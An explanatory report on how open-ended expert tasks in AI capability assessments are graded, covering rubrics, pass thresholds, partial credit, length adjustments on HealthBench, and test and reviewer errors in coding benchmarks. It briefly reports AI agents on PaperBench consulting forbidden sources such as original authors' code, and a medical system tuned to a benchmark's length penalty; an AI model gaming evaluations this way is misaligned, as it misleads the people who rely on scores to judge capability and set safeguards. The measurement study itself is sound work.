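# Grading open-ended expert tasks in AI capability assessment

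## What does grading an open-ended expert task involve?

A capability assessment tests what an AI system can do. Developers and government institutes run these assessments to compare models and to decide whether a model needs safeguards or can be released. Many of the tasks that matter for that decision are open-ended, meaning they have many acceptable answers and no answer key. Examples include writing a laboratory protocol, reporting a software vulnerability and advising on a difficult patient. Somebody has to read each answer, judge how good it is and turn that judgement into a score.

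### Why assessors gave up the answer key

For years assessors mostly avoided the problem by using multiple choice. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes grading as checking whether a model's answer belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has one member, a program can compare two strings of text. Usually the set is too large to list, because people can word the same point in countless ways. Multiple choice avoids the need for a list by offering one correct answer among several wrong ones, so anyone can mark the test without knowing the subject, and all markers will agree.

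The drawback of multiple-choice questions is that the model only has to recognize the right answer, not produce it. To see how much easier that can be, Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, where guessing would give 10%. On TruthfulQA v2, which has two options per question, it scored 83%. These results don't prove that models use such shortcuts when they can see the question, but they do mean that a high score could come from something other than knowing the answer.

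Scores also tend to fall when questions don't offer answer options. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the electric power industry, found that leading models scored about 83–86% on its multiple-choice questions and that accuracy dropped by about 27 percentage points on open-ended ones. Part of such a drop may be due to the grading rather than the models, since graders can find more to object to in an open-ended answer.

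In *Long-Form Tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink made a different complaint. They argued that short questions with one right answer test what a model knows, whereas helping a scientist also takes planning and reasoning. Their tasks therefore ask for a step-by-step plan that would take an expert several hours to write. OpenAI made a smaller change in the same direction by removing the answer options from 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory protocols. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this makes the test "harder and more realistic".

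An open-ended task has no answer options, so it also lacks an answer key that anyone could apply. For some tasks, an execution check can replace the key. The assessor runs the program or experiment and observes the result. But running an experiment can take weeks, and most assessments of laboratory plans rely on someone reading them.

### One plan, from output to headline number

In an invented example, a student is measuring the activity of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that turns a colourless compound yellow, but today every well on the plate has stayed colourless. The student gives a model the protocol and asks for a plan to find and fix the fault. The assessors know the fault because they planted it. The buffer (the solution in which the reaction runs) contains EDTA, which binds the zinc and magnesium ions that the enzyme needs to work.

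The model writes a one-page answer that identifies EDTA as the cause of the problem and explains why. It tells the student to repeat the assay in phosphate-buffered saline, a common laboratory solution without EDTA, and to run one well in the old buffer for comparison. According to the model, the diagnosis was right if the new wells turn yellow.

Before anyone grades the plan, the assessors have to decide what the grader will see. It might be the plan alone, or the plan together with the model's reasoning and a reference solution from whoever set the task. This choice can matter a good deal. When Chandak and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to grade answers to mathematics problems, its agreement with the true verdicts was 0.98 (where 1 is perfect agreement) when it had the correct answer and 0.72 when it didn't. A reference solution would presumably help less with the assay,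 since it shows only one good route among several.

The next component is the rubric, a written list of criteria, usually with points. The grader judges each criterion as met or not met, or rates it on a short scale. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks, follows a common rule that each criterion should state one requirement in words a grader can call true or false. Rubrics are often long. In *LifeSciBench*, a set of 750 life-science tasks by Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, they average 25 criteria, though five are enough here.

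| Criterion | Points | Does the plan meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names EDTA as the likely cause | 3 | Yes |
| Explains that EDTA takes away metal ions the enzyme needs | 1 | Yes |
| Replaces the buffer with one free of EDTA | 3 | Yes |
| Includes a control: fresh enzyme in a buffer that is sure to work | 2 | Graders disagree |
| States which result would confirm the diagnosis | 1 | Yes |

Without the control, the plan earns 8 points out of 10. Giving points to an answer that meets some criteria but not all is called partial credit. This rubric adds up the points for each criterion met, but under some others, an answer earns nothing beyond the first requirement it misses.

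To decide whether a plan that scored 8 succeeded, the assessors need a pass threshold, the score at or above which an answer counts as a success. Suppose they set it at 7, which matches the 70% that Liu and colleagues use. Pencharz and colleagues call a plan "feasible" if it scores at least 5 out of 10, on a scale they designed so that any plan scoring lower lacks a fundamental component. They concede that this threshold is based on the views of a small set of experts. A grading scheme's strictness, meaning how much an answer must get right before a grader accepts it, depends on both the threshold and how generously the grader reads each criterion.

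An expert grader is a person with professional knowledge of the task. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a 2026 RAND study by Dev, Paskov and colleagues, describes expert graders as the gold standard, but slow and expensive. Many assessors therefore use an autograder, a language model that marks answers, usually with the rubric in its instructions. Some use both. Pencharz and colleagues run their autograder ten times on each answer and take the median score, then ask two human experts to mark five randomly chosen "feasible" answers per task.

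In the assay case, two graders disagree about the fourth criterion. One accepts the well with the old buffer as a control. The other points out that this well should stay colourless whatever happens, so it cannot show that the enzyme and the other ingredients are sound. Adjudication is the procedure for settling a mark when graders disagree. They may talk it through, a third person may decide, or the assessors may average the marks. Depending on the result, the plan gets 8, 9 or 10 points, all of which pass if the threshold is 7, but with a threshold of 9 this one dispute would decide whether the model succeeded.

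In a full assessment, the model attempts perhaps fifty such tasks, several times each, and the assessors must combine the marks into a headline number. They can report the average score or the share of answers that passed, and the two can differ widely. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested had an average score of 0.576 but a pass rate of 36.1% on the same outputs. Someone who saw only the average might think that the model could do more than half of the work.

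### Reliability and validity

The student now follows the plan, and the wells stay colourless or nearly so. The model fixed one problem but introduced another, because the phosphate in phosphate-buffered saline inhibits alkaline phosphatase.

The criterion for the three buffer points was that the buffer contain no EDTA. The saline contains none, so awarding the points was not a grading error, and other graders would award them too.

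Grading is reliable if another grader, or the same one on another day, would give the same mark. Assessors usually study reliability through inter-rater agreement, which is how often or how closely independent graders' marks for the same answer match. A mark is valid if it shows what people take it to show, in this case that the work would succeed. The scheme is perfectly reliable on the buffer criterion, but the pass that criterion helped to produce is not valid evidence that the plan would work.

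Schoolteachers have long known that markers can agree on a score that doesn't measure the intended skill. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon give the example of a ten-word spelling test, where different markers would agree on every pupil's score but the scores would be a poor measure of how well the pupils write. They also imagine an AI marker that only measures essay length, which would be highly reproducible but useless.

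Answer length can also inflate scores, even when graders apply every criterion correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, whether or not the extra text helps anyone. OpenAI now adjusts for answer length in its scores on HealthBench, a family of tests built on health conversations. On the version for clinicians, the adjustment lowered GPT-5.5 Instant's score from 40.7 to 38.4.

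The assay rubric has a problem with content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as whether a test covers all of what it is meant to measure or only the part that is easy to measure. A grader can easily check whether a plan names EDTA, but judging whether the new buffer suits the enzyme takes more knowledge, and the rubric's writer left it out. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI, warns that automation can make this worse because it draws assessors towards whatever a machine can score. The network also separates construct validity (whether the test measures the intended ability) from external validity (whether the results hold outside the test). The assay plan fails on construct validity, and a better plan might still fail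 on external validity if the student could not carry it out.

Reliability is still necessary. If two graders give the same plan 3 and 9, at least one mark misdescribes it, and nobody can tell which from the marks alone. Christodoulou and Wheadon call reliability a prerequisite for valid conclusions, which seems right. But reliability is much easier to measure than validity, so it is tempting to report only agreement. Even a check by experts may test less than it appears to. The experts who reviewed plans for Pencharz and colleagues followed the rubric closely and did not use their own discretion. Such a check can catch an autograder that misapplies the rubric, but it would not catch the phosphate, because an expert who follows the rubric has to award the points.

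### Three sources of a wrong score

When a score is wrong, the fault may lie in the task, the rubric or the grader, and each calls for a different repair.

An ambiguous task leaves the model to guess what the assessors want. If the student had asked only "What went wrong here?", a model could have replied "There is EDTA in the buffer" and been entirely correct, but scored only 3 points out of 10. Regrading the answer would not fix this, so the assessors would have to rewrite the question and run the model again. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this problem by having reviewers confirm that every requirement in a rubric also appears in the question.

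A poor rubric gives the wrong credit even when the grader applies it faithfully. The phosphate buffer earned points it should not have. A rubric can also give too little credit. A plan that kept the old buffer and added enough zinc and magnesium to use up the EDTA might well work, but it would lose three points. Pencharz and colleagues report this problem in their own tasks, where a valid method that the rubric's writers had not foreseen receives a low score. Assessors can correct the rubric and regrade the same outputs. Doing so is a post hoc grading decision, meaning a scoring choice made after someone has seen the outputs, and such decisions carry their own risks.

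The last possibility is that the grader misapplies a clear rubric, for example by accepting the old-buffer well as a control. Autograders are also more likely than careful humans to give credit for text that is not in the answer. Pencharz and colleagues still saw this occasionally after tuning the grader's instructions.

A disagreement between graders is not enough to show where the error lies. One of the institute's tasks is to plan how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide by altering the DNA of its chloroplasts. When human experts checked a small sample of the plans that the autograder had called feasible, they marked down more than 70% of them, often because the plan relied on a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant) when the rubric required a specific one by name. By that rubric the autograder was too lenient, but Pencharz and colleagues question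 whether naming the vector really makes success more likely. If it does not, the rubric was at fault. They add that the task description was very high-level, so it is also unclear how much detail even a human expert would have thought to give. The sample was small and the models date from late 2024, so the 70% figure is not a guide to how often autograders err today.

### What hangs on the score

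Developers act on these scores. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and that rating activates safeguards. To assess GPT-6 Astra against this level, the company ran four tests of laboratory knowledge, two of them open-ended, and compared each result with a threshold based on human expert performance. Astra scored 41.36% on the protocol questions without answer options, below the threshold of 54%, and 48.44% on an open-ended test about errors in unpublished protocols, above the threshold of 36.4%. It exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company calls the thresholds indicative and also considers outside testing and laboratory studies.

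Scores can affect when a model is released and with what protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how benchmarks and expert-led tests led the company to rate the same model "Critical" in cybersecurity, and how it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. A score that is too low could let a dangerous model out without such protections, while one that is too high could keep a useful model from people, including those who defend computer systems. Regulators have also begun to consider the quality of the evidence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

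Multiple-choice tests also require these decisions. One of OpenAI's four biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it declined to answer many of the questions, and a refusal does not show that a model lacks the knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes to get a cautious upper bound, the score rose to 90%.

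## How does a rubric turn a long answer into a score?

After a grader applies a rubric, the assessors need a formula to turn the grader's verdicts on the individual criteria into a score. The assay rubric added up points. OpenAI has built three benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks, each with its own scoring rule) with more elaborate formulas: HealthBench for health advice, PaperBench for machine-learning research and FrontierScience for problems in physics, chemistry and biology. These formulas differ enough that switching from one to another can reverse the ranking of two models, even if every verdict stays the same.

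### HealthBench: points earned over points available

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. For each one, doctors listed what the model's next reply should and should not do, and gave every item a number of points, positive or negative. The score of a reply is

*score = (points of all criteria met, positive and negative) ÷ (total of the positive points)*

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the test, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is scared of needles. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for instructions on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for made-up clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. The score is the reply's total divided by 22, the sum of the positive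 points. A reply that meets all four positive criteria and avoids both faults scores 22/22, or 1. With made-up clinical information added, the same reply would score 14/22, or 0.64. A reply that only told her to consult her doctor about doses and included made-up clinical information would score −4/22, or −0.18.

The formula allows individual replies to score below zero and limits only the average for the whole test to between 0 and 1. A harmful reply therefore lowers the average more than an empty one, which scores zero. This seems sensible for medicine, where giving no answer is often better than giving a false one.

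The division puts all conversations on one scale, so one with a long rubric doesn't count for more than one with a short rubric. Negative points penalize errors that a rubric with only positive criteria would miss. For example, a reply can explain insulin well and still invent a side effect. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, call this kind of scoring "compensatory", meaning that points gained in one place can make up for points lost in another, and there is no minimum a reply has to reach.

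### PaperBench: averages up a tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, without looking at the original code. Each attempt is a whole repository of programs, which a human expert can need tens of hours to grade, so the researchers broke each task into a tree of requirements. The top requirement is that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The next level has an entry for each contribution, and the entries below get more specific until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 trees contain a total of 8,316 of these smallest items, called leaves, and each leaf either passes or fails.

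Every item in the tree also has a weight, and the score of an item above the leaves is the weighted average of the items directly below it:

*score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)*

Here *s* is the score of each lower item and *w* is its weight. The calculation starts at the leaves and works upwards, and the number at the top is the paper's score. The headline figure is the unweighted average over the 20 papers. Because the trees range from 94 to 2,551 items, a typical leaf in a small tree counts for far more in that average than one in a large tree.

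Some leaves cover whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether its output matches the published result. In principle the last kind would be enough, because replication means matching the results. Starace and colleagues added the other two so that agents would get partial credit and scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Grading only the code would also be enough in principle, since fully correct code would give the right results, but in practice nobody can be sure that code is correct without running it.

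In a hypothetical rubric for reproducing a paper, one branch covers a new training method (weight 3) and another covers a comparison with an older method (weight 1). Each branch has three leaves: the code is correct (weight 1), the code ran (weight 1) and the results match (weight 2). For the new method, the agent writes correct code and runs it but gets different results, so that branch scores 2/4. For the comparison, it writes correct code but never runs it, so that branch scores 1/4. The overall score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) ÷ 4, or about 0.44, even though the agent reproduced none of the paper's results.

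A PaperBench score therefore measures progress through the work. A score of 44% does not mean that 44% of the findings were reproduced. The best agent in the original tests scored 21.0%, and people with doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% on a subset of three papers after 48 hours of work. Those tests date from early 2025 and are now of historical interest.

### FrontierScience: ten points and a pass mark

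Each research problem in FrontierScience might take a scientist three to five hours. The scientist who writes the problem also writes a 10-point rubric for it. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a success if it earns at least 7 points, and a model's score is the share of its answers that succeed.

Some points are for intermediate steps. The rubric for a plasma physics problem, for instance, gives one point for each of several equations and 1.5 points for the condition under which the wave becomes unstable. The researchers score these steps to see where a solution went wrong, which they could not learn from checking only the final answer. They describe the items as pass-or-fail, though some of their sample rubrics include half points. In one chemistry problem, an answer earns a full point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives little control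 over certain positions in a molecule, and half a point for a vaguer mention of the limits of traditional methods. Half points distinguish more finely between answers but add another decision on which graders may disagree.

The threshold is 7 because the researchers asked the problem writers to calibrate each problem so that 7 or 8 points would mean a successful solution. What the threshold means therefore depends on dozens of separate judgements about what makes an answer good enough. Wang and colleagues point out that others could use the same rubrics with a different threshold, or report the average number of points. GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, succeeded on 25% of the research problems, and either change would have given it a different figure for the same answers.

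### The same marks, two different winners

Suppose assessors give two models a set of tasks, each with ten equally weighted criteria. Model A meets seven criteria on every task. Model B meets all ten on 60% of the tasks and three on the others.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of criteria met | 70% | 72% |
| Share of tasks with at least 7 criteria met | 100% | 60% |
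| Share of tasks with all 10 criteria met | 0% | 60% |

Model B is slightly ahead on the average, since 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 30% is 72%. With a threshold of 7, model A wins easily, but if only complete answers count, it scores zero. All these scores are correct, but they measure different things, and which one matters depends on how the answers will be used. An expert who checks and completes every answer might prefer model A, because it always leaves the same amount of work. For someone who has to follow the answer as it stands, model A is useless and model B works 60% of the time. An assessor who wants to know whether a novice could do something dangerous with the model's help should worry about this second case.

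Zheng and colleagues tried to combine a threshold with partial credit. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. An answer gets nothing unless it meets at least 10 criteria, and from there its credit rises with every further one:

*credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or zero if this is negative*

A similar rule with ten criteria and a threshold of 7 would give model A 25% and model B 60%.

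On the Chinese cases, the 11 models tested met 39.6–52.1% of the criteria on average but scored only 17.8–32.9% under this formula. Most of the drop occurs because the formula doesn't count the first nine criteria met, which lowers the scores even of answers well above the threshold. An answer that meets 15 of 30 criteria, for example, falls from 50% to 29%. GPT-5.2 met 15.6 criteria on average. If every one of its answers had met exactly that many, none would have fallen short of the threshold, and its score would have been about 32%, close to the reported 32.9%. The researchers take the drop as a sign that many answers pick up scattered points without reaching the threshold, but the size of the drop is very weak evidence of how many answers fell short.

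### When every step has to work

Averaging treats criteria as separate achievements, which is reasonable for a reply to a patient. But the steps of a laboratory protocol or a software exploit depend on one another, and one bad step can ruin everything after it. If each of ten steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all ten succeed is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Average partial credit | At least 7 steps succeed | All 10 steps succeed |
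|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 98.7% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | over 99.9% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time fails to complete the whole task correctly about two times in three, yet it would score 90% on partial credit and pass nearly every task with a threshold of 7. The table also shows that when a model improves from 90% to 95% per step, its partial credit rises by only 5 points while its rate of complete success rises by 25 points, so an assessor who looked only at partial credit might think the model had almost stopped improving.

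With weak models, counting only complete successes can easily hide a large improvement. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes all ten steps about once in a thousand attempts, and a model at 70% does so about once in 35. On a test with fifty tasks, both would probably score close to zero, while partial credit would show a rise from 50% to 70%. This is a good reason to award partial credit in an assessment meant to give early warning, as long as nobody mistakes it for a success rate.

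Real steps are seldom independent. A model that has misunderstood the task will probably fail several steps at once, so its failures are concentrated in fewer attempts. If a model passes each of ten steps 90% of the time, its rate of complete success could be anything from 0% to 90%, depending on how the failures are spread across attempts. Models A and B are extreme cases. If their average scores were independent chances of passing each step, both would succeed completely on 3–4% of tasks, but the true figures are 0% and 60%. Multiplying the per-step rates is useful as a warning, but it can't replace counting the complete successes.

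It also assumes that nobody notices a failed step and tries again. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, and the person doing the work always notices a failure and gets one more independent try, the chance of success rises to 99% for each step and 90% for all ten. Whether a failure is visible at the time can matter as much as how often it happens, and a rubric for a written plan rarely covers whether failures would be visible.

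PaperBench provides some direct evidence that credit for early steps is a poor guide to the rest. Starace and colleagues made a cheaper version that grades only whether the code looks correct, without running it, which cut grading costs by about 85%. For OpenAI's o1, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so one explained less than a quarter of the variation in the other. This result comes from a single model on 20 papers, and the researchers recommend the cheaper version only as a rough first indication.

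### Weights, penalties and criteria that sink an answer

Assessors can weight some criteria more heavily than others. PaperBench weights each item by its importance to the paper, not its difficulty, so an agent with limited time does best to start with the main findings. If the weights reflected difficulty, an agent could score well by solving a hard side problem and ignoring the central claim. Difficulty weights might still suit assessors who mainly want to distinguish between strong models, but the score would be harder to interpret as a measure of useful work.

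Zheng and colleagues gave all 30 criteria equal weight, and they concede that this ignores how serious an error is. The models met 60.2% of the general criteria that recur in many cases, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the clinical content of the particular case. With equal weights, a disclaimer can offset a missing drug dose. In one case, a cancer patient probably had inflamed lungs as a side effect of immunotherapy. Every model left out the same specialist tests and management steps, yet the models still met 27.6% of the criteria on average. However, almost none of the answers that reached the threshold did so on general criteria alone.

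In the HealthBench formula, a given penalty lowers the score less when the rubric has more positive points. The made-up information in the insulin example loses 8 points in a rubric with 22 positive points, which lowers the score by 36 percentage points. In a rubric with 60 positive points, the same penalty would lower it by only 13, so the writers would have to enlarge the penalty to keep its effect the same. An answer can also offset a penalty by earning points on other criteria, as in the reply that contains an invented fact and still scores 0.64.

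Some errors are too serious for points earned elsewhere to offset. The plan for the alkaline phosphatase assay fails if the new buffer inhibits the enzyme, no matter how well the plan explains the role of EDTA. The assessors could make "the buffer does not inhibit the enzyme" an essential criterion and give zero to any plan that doesn't meet it. Or they could cap such a plan's score below the pass mark, so that it still earns some points for its diagnosis.

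PaperBench uses zeros of this kind in two places. An agent that doesn't supply a script to run all its experiments gets no credit for any leaf about running the code or matching results, though it can still earn points for the code itself. An agent that looks at a forbidden source, such as the original authors' code, gets zero for the whole paper. Starace and colleagues found 10 such cases in 646 runs. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a framework for testing health assistants that talk to patients, gets a similar result with a cumulative scale. A conversation can earn a higher mark only if it also meets the requirements of every lower one, so an assistant that is overtly judgmental about a patient's choices gets the lowest mark for conversation, however clear and concise it is.

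Grading errors compound across essential criteria, just as failed steps do. Suppose a grader wrongly fails a sound answer on 5% of criteria, independently each time. With three essential criteria, 14% of flawless answers would get zero, rising to 40% if all ten criteria were essential. If the score were an average of the criteria instead, the same errors would lower a flawless answer's expected score by only 5%. It therefore makes sense to limit essential criteria to a few without which the work would fail and which a grader can judge reliably. The buffer criterion meets the first condition, but only a grader who knows the enzyme can judge it reliably.

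### Why longer answers score higher

Most rubric criteria award points for including something, and fewer deduct points for faults. In HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 8% concern communication quality. A model that adds a paragraph may meet another criterion, and it loses points only if the paragraph contains one of the listed faults. Autograders may also be biased toward longer answers, but this scoring would favor them even if every verdict were correct.

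In 2025, doctors who wrote their replies without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench. Doctors who could use models from April of that year scored 0.48, about the same as the 0.49 that the models scored alone. Some of the gap between the two groups of doctors may reflect real omissions. But some may also come from the rubric, which checks coverage and gives little credit for leaving things out, while doctors are used to telling a patient only the two or three things that matter most.

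OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) introduced the company's adjustment for length in April 2026. To work it out, the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with the length of the answer. It then drew a straight line through the results and subtracted the effect. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), about a model from another developer, gives the formula:

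*adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)*

Here *s* is the original score, between 0 and 1, and length is in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. The constant *c* differs between versions of the test. On a scale of 0 to 100, every 500 extra characters lower the score by 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on a harder selection of its conversations, 1.47 on the version for clinicians and 0.20 on a version with a small set of behaviours that doctors agreed were critical. The last figure fits the idea that longer answers score higher because they cover more criteria, since a short list leaves little to gain. But models also score about 95 on that version, so length could not help much anyway.

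The adjustment changes the order of OpenAI's models on HealthBench considerably:

| Model | Original score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, moves from fifth place, behind GPT-5.5 and three models from 2025, to first. Astra's lead is small, and OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is close to the point where differences between leading models are mostly noise. OpenAI recommends the version for clinicians instead, on which Astra scored 68.2 before the adjustment and 64.7 after it.

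It is less clear how far to trust the adjusted scores. Some of the extra text in a longer answer is padding and some is useful, but a linear adjustment deducts the same amount for both. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers can be better when they add valuable information. It also measured the effect of length only on its own models, and another developer's model might gain more or less from each extra paragraph.

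This matters because other developers have begun to use the same constants. On the harder selection of HealthBench, KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 41.21. Their answers averaged roughly 4,100 and 1,700 characters, so their original scores work out to about 42 and 39. The adjustment turns KMed-31B's three-point lead into a 16-point deficit. A patient may well prefer the shorter answers, but a comparison that depends this heavily on the adjustment should report both scores, as OpenAI's tables do.

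Assessors can also grade brevity directly. *PatientAgentBench* has a separate rubric for conversation quality, under which graders consider whether the length suits the situation and give the lowest mark when verbosity obscures the key information. This takes more judgement than counting characters, so graders will presumably disagree more.

Once a length penalty is public, developers can tune their systems to it. OpenAI leaves the details of the penalty out of the prompts when it tests its models, but *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system of several cooperating models whose developers tuned it to the clinicians' version of HealthBench. In a sample of 525 answers, those under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out content that earned rubric points, and beyond 5,000 characters the penalty outweighed the gain. The developers then told the system to aim for 2,000–3,000 characters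 and to cut filler but never drug doses, warning signs or other items likely to earn points. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. At a penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, that is worth 4.7 points even if the rubric score stays the same. Cutting filler probably helped readers too.

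## How much does the strictness of grading change the result?

Every scoring formula depends on a grader's verdicts, which would differ if the grader were stricter or more lenient. A strict grader sometimes fails work that is good enough, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls a false negative, and a lenient grader sometimes passes work that isn't, which it calls a false positive. The FrontierCode benchmark, built by the software company Cognition, tests whether models can write code that a real project would accept.

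Software is well suited to measuring both errors because assessors can grade the same code twice, once by running tests on it and once by showing it to the people who would have to use and maintain it.

### How the two errors distort a score

Suppose a model succeeds on a share *t* of its tasks. The grader wrongly fails a share *a* of the good answers and wrongly passes a share *b* of the bad ones. The measured success rate is then

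*measured rate = t × (1 − a) + (1 − t) × b*

One estimate of these error rates comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks come from the history of real software projects. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve drew 30 of its tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and asked a language model to judge whether the code really solved the problem. By that judge's verdicts, the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If those rates held for every model, they would have this effect:

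| True success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 69% |

The errors raise the scores of weak models, lower those of strong ones and shrink the differences between them. A true lead of 40 points becomes 27. For a weak model, false positives matter most, because the grader has many bad answers it could pass by mistake. In the first row, half of the passes are mistakes. Making a grader stricter usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so it can change a score a lot without making it more accurate.

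### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

A test can only catch faults its author thought to check for. METR's August 2025 *Research Update* described a small experiment on how much tests miss. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The code passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. Staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none could be accepted into the project without changes.

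Four of those 15 had passed the tests. The staff estimated that these four needed an average of 26 minutes of repairs, on tasks that had taken the human developers an average of 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one got the core function wrong.

That sample was very small, and the reviewers were outsiders who knew that a model had written the code. In March 2026 the organization published a larger study in which the reviewers were maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. It used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model gets a description of a fault or missing feature and the code as it was before the developers dealt with it. The model then writes a change, which must pass hidden tests.

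Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks. The changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they would with any other proposal, and the researchers did not tell them which changes came from a model. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. The researchers asked them to ignore missing tests, so the standard was a little lower than usual.

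Maintainers are not perfectly consistent judges, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. To allow for this, the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers then divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

*corrected rate = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ share of known-good human changes accepted*

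For example, if reviewers accept 70% of good human work and 35% of a model's work, the model's corrected rate is 50%. The correction divides 35% by 70% because these reviewers would accept only 70% of the model's work even if all of it were as good as the human work.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 35 percentage points below the automated test score before this correction and 24 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after correction. So nearly a third of the 35-point gap reflects how strict the maintainers were with everyone.

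The correction assumes that reviewers never accept bad work. If they accepted 10% of it, a raw rate of 35% in the example would correspond to a true rate of about 42%, not 50%. The 68% also comes from only 47 changes, and the study's margins of error don't account for the uncertainty in that figure. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be between 55% and 81%, which alone would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. There is clearly a gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

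The corrected gap also depended on whose standards applied. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Some rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the fault, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

Strictness makes an even bigger difference when researchers convert scores into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are uncertain because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but the sixfold difference is large enough to take seriously.

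The researchers caution that the study doesn't show a limit on what the models could do. The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might well fix many of the faults. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally help them. The gap seemed to widen by nearly 10 points a year with newer models, but this depended on which models the researchers included, and they consider it only suggestive. The newest model in the study is now about a year old.

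### Tests that reject correct code

To save the maintainers' time, the researchers assumed any change that failed the tests would also fail review. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that many tests in the same benchmark reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they flagged.

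They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were "narrow": they required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests were "wide": they checked for functions the task description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

In one task, the model must make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often repaired the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

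The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model kept failing them. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the unaudited tasks may be flawed too.

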